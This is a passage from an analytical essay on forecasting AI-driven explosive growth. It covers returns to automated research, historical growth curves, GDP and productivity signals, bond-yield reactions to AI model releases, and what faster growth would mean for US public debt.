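Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as AI roughly doubling the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it, and that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead.

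A doubling of pace could come from a single large increase in research effort, whose effect fades in Jones's model, or from the early stage of an explosion. To tell these explanations apart, METR would have to repeat the assessment and see whether the pace rises further as the models improve. In either case, a doubled pace halves the time a regulator has to test each new model.

### Two attempts to combine the numbers

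Cunningham and colleagues combine the parameters in one calculation. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to this score. If the returns to research are 1, research effort also has to double to produce the next doubling of efficiency. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 percent.

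To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

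Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. If AI software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the loop already sustains itself. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the first 8 points had brought no benefit, the last 8 would have brought nearly 19 percent each. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times, as in the survey of technical workers, would give only 2 to 4 percent per point.

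They also warn that an acceleration may be narrow or brief. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on one process and half on another. If AI cuts the computing power needed for the second process to almost nothing, the whole run still needs about half as much as before, and further improvements to that process save very little. Progress would speed up and then stall. AI might also improve quickly at research problems whose answers a computer can check, but slowly at tasks such as managing a building site. AI research could then accelerate without much effect on economic growth.

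Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the single score combines. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI already performs. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. In Tadepalli's model an explosion requires both, because the tasks that people still do limit research if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

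Each kind of progress has its own returns, and each must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff gives returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability from METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI automate 60 percent of the remaining human work. The returns to capability are 3.45 after removing the part due to more computing power, with σ between research tasks at 0.61.

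In 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli notes that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on how wide a range each input gets. The more robust finding is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of cases, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

The model's most important omission is probably computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's discount would lower the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.36. Tadepalli also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just another efficiency gain, which could make the estimate too low. METR's tasks are tidier than most research, so the capability figure may be too high.

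Both papers put the central estimate of returns close to 1, but the two estimates are not independent because they use some of the same data on software efficiency and staff growth.

Tadepalli suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency gains, and calculates that reducing the returns by about 6 percent would be enough at the central estimate. That number is too uncertain to rely on, because the plausible range for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A small reduction near the threshold would also make little difference to progress over the next few years.

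### Experiments and data that would narrow the range

A lab could learn much more about σ by varying how much computing power its researchers get. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful innovations they find. The table shows predicted research output for different values of σ, with normal output set to 1, if computing power and researchers matter equally at the start.

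| σ | Computing power cut to a tenth | Computing power doubled | Computing power raised tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Doubling a team's compute budget would hardly distinguish a value of 0.5 from one of 2.58, because research output is so hard to measure. If the budget were cut to a tenth, the outputs predicted by the two values would differ by a factor of about 2.5, and the cut would free chips for other teams. It would have to last long enough for researchers to change how they work, since a team that suddenly loses its chips may waste the first few weeks.

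Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A lab could vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The managers would be guessing, but asking them would cost almost nothing.

Two other experiments would test the assumptions behind the estimates of returns. Researchers could develop methods on small models and check how many still work on large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace large ones. They could also change the algorithm while holding the training data fixed, then change the data while holding the algorithm fixed, to separate the contributions of each. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from better data. Few organisations can run either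 experiment at the scale of the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others, to measure how much better AI raises research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on their estimate the threshold is a 15 percent productivity gain between the two. A trial could more easily detect the effect with models five points apart, where the threshold would be a doubling. They also want to know how AI systems working alone perform on real problems in training language models, not only on benchmarks.

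Labs could fill some of the gaps without experiments by disclosing data they already have. Outsiders are uncertain how much computing power has been used to train models since 2024, which makes their estimates of how fast software has improved since then uncertain too. They have almost no data on how much labs spend on running AI models for research, and they cannot tell how many of the labs' staff are researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish these figures, along with total research spending and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

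Tadepalli's simulations suggest asking first for the rate of efficiency progress, because knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11 percent, and no other input would remove more than 2 percent. A government should probably also ask how spending is split between researchers and computing power, because Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and so could not rank the value of information about them. Labs may object that such figures would help their competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, but labs could give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

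## What growth history, current statistics and bond markets can reveal

AI companies hold the best evidence on whether research is speeding up, but the history of growth, the national accounts and government bond prices are open to everyone. How useful this public evidence is to a government depends on when it arrives. If a new tax takes two years to design and pass, even a reliable sign that appears one year before explosive growth comes too late.

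### A singularity due in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, as Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. But the curve itself was a serious attempt to describe the data:

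N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is world population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. The formula gives 2.7 billion people for 1958, 5.5 billion for 1993 and 179 billion when one year is left. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

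Anyone watching the growth rate could have spotted the failure sooner, because the population level appeared to fit the formula for years after growth began to fall. The formula implies growth of 2.1 percent a year in 1980 and 2.9 percent in 1993. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that explains why the curve had fitted so well. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and more people had more ideas. Suppose that output is A × N^(2/3), where A is technology, N is population and the remaining third of the exponent belongs to land, which is fixed. Income per person is then A/N^(1/3). If population always grows until income returns to subsistence, N rises with the cube of A, so 1 percent better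 technology supports about 3 percent more people. In Romer's equation, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people looking for them. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which produces a curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

Jones's equation can produce acceleration too. Putting N = A³ into it gives

g = N^λ / A^β = A^(3λ−β)

so growth speeds up whenever the returns to research, λ/β, are above one third. Even the 0.35 that Korinek and colleagues use for the modern American economy would just be enough.

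The mechanism broke down when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Kremer adjusted the model to allow for this, which von Foerster had not done.

Growth has since been steady, and Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, about 2 percent a year in the United States. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that we should expect this when ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers grows exponentially. The same equations therefore account for both the ancient acceleration and the modern steadiness, depending on whether extra output creates extra researchers. AI could restore that link, because companies can use output to buy machines that do research, but we can't tell whether it will by extending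 either trend.

### Roodman's fit

Roodman applied von Foerster's idea to gross world product instead of population. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people produced perhaps $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when output was $74 trillion. Since a smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, Roodman added random shocks and simulated 10,000 futures. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that, under the model, growth has an even chance of reaching 30 percent a year by 2043.

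The model also gives a probability of 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. No forecast of the world economy warrants that much certainty. As Roodman explains, the simulations allow for bad luck and for errors in estimating the parameters, but they assume the equation has the right form. Von Foerster's margin of error of five and a half years had the same limitation.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next observation fell among the model's simulated paths. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly from the lowest paths to the highest. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90 percent of the paths, and all four observations since 1990 were unusually low. The gap between the model and actual output has probably widened. The simplest version of Roodman's curve implies that the world economy should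 be growing by nearly 9 percent a year in 2026, about three times its recent rate.

As growth falls short of forecasts, the predicted singularity moves further into the future. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* (TAI is transformative AI) compares this to nuclear fusion, which always seems to be twenty years away, and suggests using a later date with a much wider range. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fits similar curves and gets 2052, plus or minus ten years. This result adds little support because both models are fitted to much the same historical data.

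Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047 but uses it mainly to challenge the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less. This seems the right use. The historical record is available decades before any decision. It doesn't help set a budget for 2028, but it is enough for a choice like Open Philanthropy's, which depended on whether the probability of explosive growth was close to zero.

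### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for warning signs in American statistics. The underlying model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like). Information capital improves quickly, and if it can easily replace labour (σ above 1), it takes over a growing share of production and growth accelerates.

In one simulation, σ is 1.25, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus looked for six signs of such a path in data up to about 2015, and defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year.

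| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: singularity around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes: singularity more than 100 years away |
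| Hidden gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. On average, they were shifting slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The dates in the table come from straight-line projections, but the quantities projected would not change at a constant rate. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 points a year since 2000, and Nordhaus asked when it would reach 80 percent, the level at which simulated growth passes 20 percent. An economy heading for a singularity could at first look much like the one he measured. If σ is 1.25, capital's share starts at 40 percent, and effective capital per worker (quantity times quality) grows by 13 percent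 a year, capital's share rises by only 0.6 points in the first year and reaches 80 percent about seven decades later.

On that path, slow warning does no harm, because there are decades to respond. If AI itself raised σ by learning to do new kinds of work, the tests would provide much less warning, because past data cannot show a change that has not happened yet.

Some of the results would look different in late 2026. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus measured capital's share differently and warned that housing and measurement problems might explain part of its rise, but a singularity would require a shift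 in this direction. Spending on data centres has presumably raised the share of information capital too.

Productivity is the more important test, and its growth is still not unusual. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That rate is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

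### What one quarter of growth is worth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is twice the usual rate. The growth is connected with AI because companies are spending heavily on data centres, and construction counts as output while it is going on. This spending is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not yet that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

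An annual rate of 4.3 percent means that the economy was only about 1.1 percent larger than in the previous quarter. Small shifts in timing can change the annual rate a lot. In the third quarter of 2020, American output grew at an annual rate of about 35 percent, but this was a rebound as businesses reopened after the first wave of Covid-19, not the start of explosive growth.

Suppose that quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is roughly right for calm periods. With a trend of 2 percent, growth would then reach 4.3 percent or more in about one quarter in every five or six. After seeing one quarter of 4.3 percent growth, an official who had put the probability of a new 5 percent trend at 10 percent should raise it to about 14 percent. That would change a decision only if the threshold for acting lay between 10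 and 14 percent, as it did in the payment-system example at the start, where it was 12 percent.

More quarters of data help, but the number needed depends on the size of the change. The table shows how long an official would have to watch to tell a new growth trend from the old 2 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. The calculation assumes that the trend changes all at once and that growth fluctuates independently from quarter to quarter.

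| New trend growth | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 68 years |
| 3% | 17 years |
| 5% | 2 years |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 30% | 3 months |

Quarterly GDP could therefore never confirm the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti project in time to inform a decision, but a budget office doesn't urgently need to know whether trend growth is 2 or 2.5 percent. If growth jumped to 10 percent, the statistics would show it within a couple of quarters, though a government might have wanted to act before the jump.

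### How long it takes to detect an acceleration

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work out how early a better-informed observer could notice explosive growth from automated research. They use the same feedback loop as Ord, but progress comes in separate improvements at random times. Each improvement multiplies the capability of AI software by the same factor, and the next then tends to arrive sooner.

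The idealized observer sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and how sharply progress would accelerate in an explosion. After a fixed number of improvements, it decides whether progress is accelerating or steady, with a 5 percent chance of error in either case. In the numerical example, λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and software capability initially doubles about every four and a half months. Without randomness, the model reaches infinity after 16.7 months.

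| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

An observer can recognise an explosion with most of the time still to go if progress comes in many small steps, but has very little warning if it comes in a few large ones. The first few waiting times between improvements are nearly the same whether or not progress is accelerating, and random variation hides the difference. The evidence then grows with the cube of the number of improvements, so detecting an acceleration half as strong takes only about 1.6 times as many improvements.

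Li and colleagues also calculate when a government has to start responding. Suppose that each improvement doubles capability and that safeguards take twelve months to put in place. To be 95 percent sure of finishing in time, the government has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the wait is 4.5 months from the outset, so a government that waited for even the first evidence of acceleration would start too late. Waiting also does not make the forecast more precise in relative terms, because even with all the parameters known, the uncertainty stays a constant proportion of the remaining time.

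These numbers are illustrations, and Li and colleagues say they are not forecasts. Real data offer no obvious way to measure the size of an improvement, so a new training method might count as one improvement or as fifty. Observers also see model releases and published papers, not each idea as it starts to affect research, and they do not know the starting pace. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of improvements required by about 60 percent.

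Still, it takes about two years of quarterly GDP figures to recognise a jump to 5 percent growth, and in three of the four rows above, the whole explosion is over sooner than that. A regulator worried about a software-driven explosion would need measurements from inside the labs. The case for preparing before any clear signal is strongest where preparation takes longest.

### When GDP moves too late, or not at all

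GDP might also be the wrong thing to watch. A common definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to more than double within four years, but *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* argues that what matters for planning is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out. According to the post, this point is reasonably likely to come several years before growth takes off, though it could also come several years after.

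AI could become dangerous before it raises GDP. An AI company with a very capable system might use it for research instead of selling it. Other firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and regulators may keep it out of hospitals or courts for even longer. Meanwhile, the same system could already be good enough to break into computer networks or help design a weapon.

Growth statistics can also miss the benefits of new goods, a problem that arises in Trammell's argument about full automation. When a new good appears, statisticians have no earlier price to compare with its current one. For example, a household might spend $100 in each of two years while the prices of everything it used to buy stay the same. In the second year, it spends $40 of the $100 on a new medical treatment for which it would have paid $400. The household is far better off, but the statistics show no growth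 because its total spending and the measured prices haven't changed.

The first of two replies is that AI on a transformative scale needs chips, buildings and power stations, which appear in the accounts when companies build them, before anyone sees the benefits. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, AI-driven business investment was one reason the government revised its growth estimate upwards. This is a good reply to the idea that the economy could be transformed without leaving a trace in the statistics. It is less reassuring if software can improve itself very quickly on existing chips, which is when early warning would be most valuable.

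The other reply is that measured GDP, or something close to it, is what matters for many decisions. Governments tax incomes and sales in dollars and repay their debts in dollars. The household with the new treatment is happier with its $100 but pays no more sales tax. A finance ministry can therefore keep using the national accounts for the budget, but the ministry responsible for AI safety can't rely on them at all, because they don't measure what AI can do.

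### What interest rates should show

Investors have money at stake and don't have to wait for the statistics. If they expected explosive growth, that should affect how much they want to save and therefore the interest rate.

Suppose that an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to someone who consumes c. With θ at 2, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much. Let ρ be the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience (the same letter stood for something else in the production function), g the growth of consumption, and x the yearly probability of human extinction. A dollar saved today returns 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. People are content with what they save when a dollar spent now is worth as much as a dollar saved:

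1 = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − x) × (1 + g)^(−θ)

When all the rates are small, this is very nearly

r = ρ + θg + x

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so either belief pushes interest rates up. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 2, growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate r is 5 percent. Raising expected growth to 5 percent would raise r to 11 percent, as would adding a 6 percent yearly risk of extinction while growth stays at 2 percent. Greater uncertainty about the future lowers interest rates, because people save more as a precaution.

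Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish first posted this argument about AI in January 2023. If it is right, low long-term rates would mean that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. The June 2026 version of their paper also compares countries and finds that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026).

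The argument is much better at ruling out that investors are certain of explosive growth than at ruling out that they give it a modest probability. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will be 30 percent a year for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. Average expected growth is then 4.8 percent, so the simple formula would raise r by 5.6 points. The formula overstates the effect of such lopsided beliefs because, if growth explodes, people will be almost fourteen times as rich in ten years and an extra dollar will be worth next to nothing to them. A 10 percent chance of that outcome lowers the value today of a ten-year bond by about 10 percent, which raises its annual yield by only 1.05 points. Long-term rates can easily move by a point for reasons unrelated to AI, so a government could not detect such a belief from the level of interest rates. It also could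 not tell whether investors were hopeful or afraid, because a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would have almost exactly the same effect.

### Falling yields around new models

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at the days around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The theory suggests that impressive models should push long-term yields up, but both an early draft from July 2025 and the July 2026 version found that yields fell.

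Yields on long-term US government bonds started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access, and were still lower six weeks after it. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, which is large for this market. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved similarly.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of different bonds they examined, they found that falls as large as those within 15 days of a release would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. For a 30-day window, the figure is 13 percent. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the shorter window, and it assumes that companies do not time their releases around other events that move markets. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases with central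 bank meetings, technology conferences and economic announcements, but these did not explain the falls that followed good news about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi identified good news using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group. They barely changed around the second, when one might have expected them to rise. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these disappointing releases contained some good news, since forecasters then became slightly more confident that AI would match human intelligence by 2040.

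So bond investors seem to respond to AI, but it is much harder to work out what they believe. Taken literally, the interest-rate equation implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme event (extinction, or abundance so great that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over all 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is difficult to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI persuaded investors to lower their growth expectations by three quarters of the normal rate. A large fall in the chance of extinction is hardly more plausible as the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change their relative prices, but at long maturities these moved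 as well.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several ways yields can fall while expected growth rises. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds gain little and may lose wages, so they save more because they expect to be poorer. In Ricardo Caballero's version, wealthy households save a large part of their gains from the AI boom, and some of that saving goes into government bonds. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but it mostly did not.

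Other market evidence conflicts with the bond result. Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the study, found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a paper that Andrews and Farboodi also cite, Wachter and Wachter argue that the amount technology companies are investing in AI and the industry's own forecasts imply high expected growth, though with great uncertainty.

 

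Wachter and Wachter argue that the amount technology companies are investing in AI and the industry's own forecasts together imply high expected growth, though with great uncertainty.

Bond prices are the fastest of these signals, since they change daily and moved even before the models came out. But before acting on them, a government would have to decide why they moved. If yields are falling because investors expect slow growth, a finance ministry should plan for weak tax revenue. If Maresca's explanation is right, the economy will grow faster while income moves from wages to shares, and the ministry should worry more about which kinds of income it taxes. Data on wages, profits and who is buying the bonds could help distinguish the two explanations, and governments already collect most of it.

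## Public debt and interest rates

Finance ministries decide every year how much to borrow, and central banks decide on interest rates several times a year. Both decisions depend on expected growth, so they are a fair test of how much growth models of AI can help policymakers.

### What faster growth does to debt

Economists measure public debt against GDP because a bigger economy can pay more tax. Write d for debt as a share of GDP, r for the interest rate the government pays, g for economic growth, and b for the primary balance, which is tax revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. Then, approximately,

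change in d = (r − g) × d − b

Here r and g must both include inflation or both leave it out. If debt equals GDP and r is one percentage point above g, the government needs a primary surplus of 1 percent of GDP to keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady. If r is one point below g, it can run a primary deficit of 1 percent of GDP every year without raising the ratio.

Explosive growth looks like a gift to a government in debt, because it raises g. But it would probably raise r too. If r = ρ + θg, as in the argument about savers in the previous section (leaving out extinction), then

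r − g = ρ + (θ − 1)g

The effect of faster growth on public debt depends on θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, faster growth leaves the gap between the interest rate r and the growth rate g unchanged. If θ is 2, each extra percentage point of growth widens the gap by one point, making new debt harder to carry. New debt becomes easier to carry only if θ is below 1.

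The equation estimates the size of the gap poorly. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 2 and growth at 2 percent, it gives a gap of 3 points, but the American government's actual gap is much smaller. In its latest ten-year outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) projects that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Primary deficits of roughly 2 percent of GDP a year account for nearly all of that rise, so the implied gap is close to zero. Investors presumably accept a low rate on government bonds because the bonds are safe and easy to sell. The equation is therefore more useful for judging which way the gap would move than for estimating its size.

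The interest on debt that the government has already issued at a fixed rate, however, doesn't change when growth picks up. Suppose debt equals GDP, the primary budget is balanced, and growth and the interest rate are both 2 percent after inflation, so the ratio of debt to GDP is steady. Growth then jumps unexpectedly to 5 percent and stays there. Each year the government replaces a fifth of its old debt with new debt at the new rate, which is 3.5, 5 or 8 percent depending on θ.

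| θ | New interest rate | Debt after 3 years (% of GDP) | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 93 | 89 | 83 |
| 1 | 5% | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 8% | 95 | 98 | 113 |

In every row the ratio falls at first, because growth shrinks the old debt relative to GDP. With θ at 2, it is back above 100 percent by the sixth year and keeps rising.

The example holds the primary balance at zero, but growth would change that balance as well. In 2026 the American government collects 17.5 percent of GDP in revenue and spends about 20.1 percent on everything except interest. If GDP were 10 percent larger and the government spent no more dollars than planned, that spending would fall to 18.3 percent of GDP and the primary deficit would shrink from 2.6 percent to 0.8 percent. Growth of 5 percent a year instead of 2 would produce the extra 10 percent in a little over three years.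 This gain could outweigh even a large rise in interest rates, provided the government didn't spend it. But voters in a richer country may well want better hospitals and pensions, and the state pensions of new American retirees already rise with average wages.

### What budget models assume about AI

CBO assumes in its forecast that AI will add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. That is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points and far below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. If AI added 0.68 points instead, GDP would be about 6 percent larger by 2036 and debt that year would be about 113 percent of GDP rather than 120, before counting extra tax revenue or higher interest rates. Debt would still be rising. *An Update on The Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale 2026) reports that CBO projects debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056 if current law doesn't change.

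In the Brookings Institution working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) asked whether AI could prevent this. They simulated the federal budget over ten years in four scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity across the economy, as earlier technologies did. In the second, it also disrupts the labour market. In the third, it mainly improves health. The fourth scenario combines all three effects.

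A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036, when CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion. But Harris and colleagues find that five side effects specific to AI could take back more than half of the gain:

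- People live longer and draw pensions and medical benefits for more years.
- Displaced workers need income support.
- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race pushes up defence spending.

A cure for a common cancer would be one of the best things AI could do, but it would also make the pension system more expensive, because people would live longer and collect their pensions for more years.

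Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable does. But even the optimistic scenarios leave a deficit, so a government that wants to balance its budget has to raise taxes or cut spending in every scenario. A better growth forecast would only help it decide by how much.

The Budget Lab at Yale modelled a smaller acceleration and looked more closely at the effects on workers. Its economists assumed that productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports the results.

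| Scenario | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3 |
| AI surge, fewer people in work, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| AI surge, fewer people in work, $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |

With full employment, the productivity surge improves the debt ratio by about 18 points. If many people leave the workforce and the government supports them at about the level of the average retirement benefit, the improvement is only 6 points. About two thirds of the budget benefit can therefore depend on employment and government support, even if productivity is the same. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI seemed unlikely to be a free, unlimited source of money.

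Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look further ahead. They work out what different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for capital would mean for federal debt. They don't try to pick the most likely scenario, but they argue that policies that work across several of them would be especially valuable. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

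Congress could reasonably prefer to wait and see, and waiting would add little to the debt ratio if growth is about to become very fast. If trend growth jumped to 5 percent, it would be visible in the GDP statistics within about two years, and at the current pace the debt ratio would rise by only about 4 points by then. But a trend of 3 percent would take 17 years to recognise, and the ratio would rise by more than 30 points over that time. The accelerations in Yale's model and in CBO's projections are smaller still, so waiting for proof of either would amount to deciding not to act.

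### Should a small chance of explosive growth change borrowing today?

None of these budget models includes explosive growth. It may be an unlikely outcome that matters more than all the others, so it is worth checking whether including it would change the decision.

Suppose a government believes, like the investors in the previous section's bond example, that there is a 10 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth for a decade, and that growth will otherwise be 2 percent. It is considering borrowing $100 billion for a project and repaying the money in ten years. If growth explodes, taxpayers will be so rich that they hardly notice the repayment, so this possibility lowers the expected burden by about 10 percent. A project with benefits worth $95 billion becomes worthwhile, but one with benefits worth $80 billion does not.

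Even this discount exists only if investors think an explosion is less likely than the government does. Investors who also put the probability at 10 percent would demand about 1.05 percentage points more interest a year. Over ten years, that would add about 11 percent to the repayment and cancel the discount. A finance minister who wants to borrow more because of AI is in effect assuming that bond investors underestimate the chance of an explosion.

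The probability of such an outcome is also hard to estimate. In a survey described by the economics blog Money and Banking, economists gave rapid progress in AI by 2030 an average probability of 14 percent. That scenario concerns what AI can do. The probability of 30 percent growth should be lower, because the weak links and slow investment discussed in earlier sections might limit growth even if AI is very capable.

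Governments also have a reason to borrow less. If AI displaced millions of workers before it raised tax revenue much, a government would have to borrow to support them, which would be easier if it had less debt. This could happen whether growth was 4 percent or 40 percent.

The tail matters much more for the kind of debt a government issues. Suppose again that debt equals GDP and the primary budget balances, but growth is 30 percent a year for ten years. If all the debt has a fixed rate of 2 percent after inflation and comes due at the end, it shrinks to 9 percent of GDP. If the government instead has to renew all of it every year, the exact version of the savers' equation, with ρ at 1 percent, gives a ratio of about 110 percent when θ is 1 and about 1,500 percent when θ is 2. A government would raise taxes or default long before its debt reached 1,500 percent of GDP, and the equation overstates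 the interest rate on safe bonds. Still, the same boom could nearly wipe out the burden of long-term fixed-rate debt but put a government that relies on short-term debt in serious trouble.

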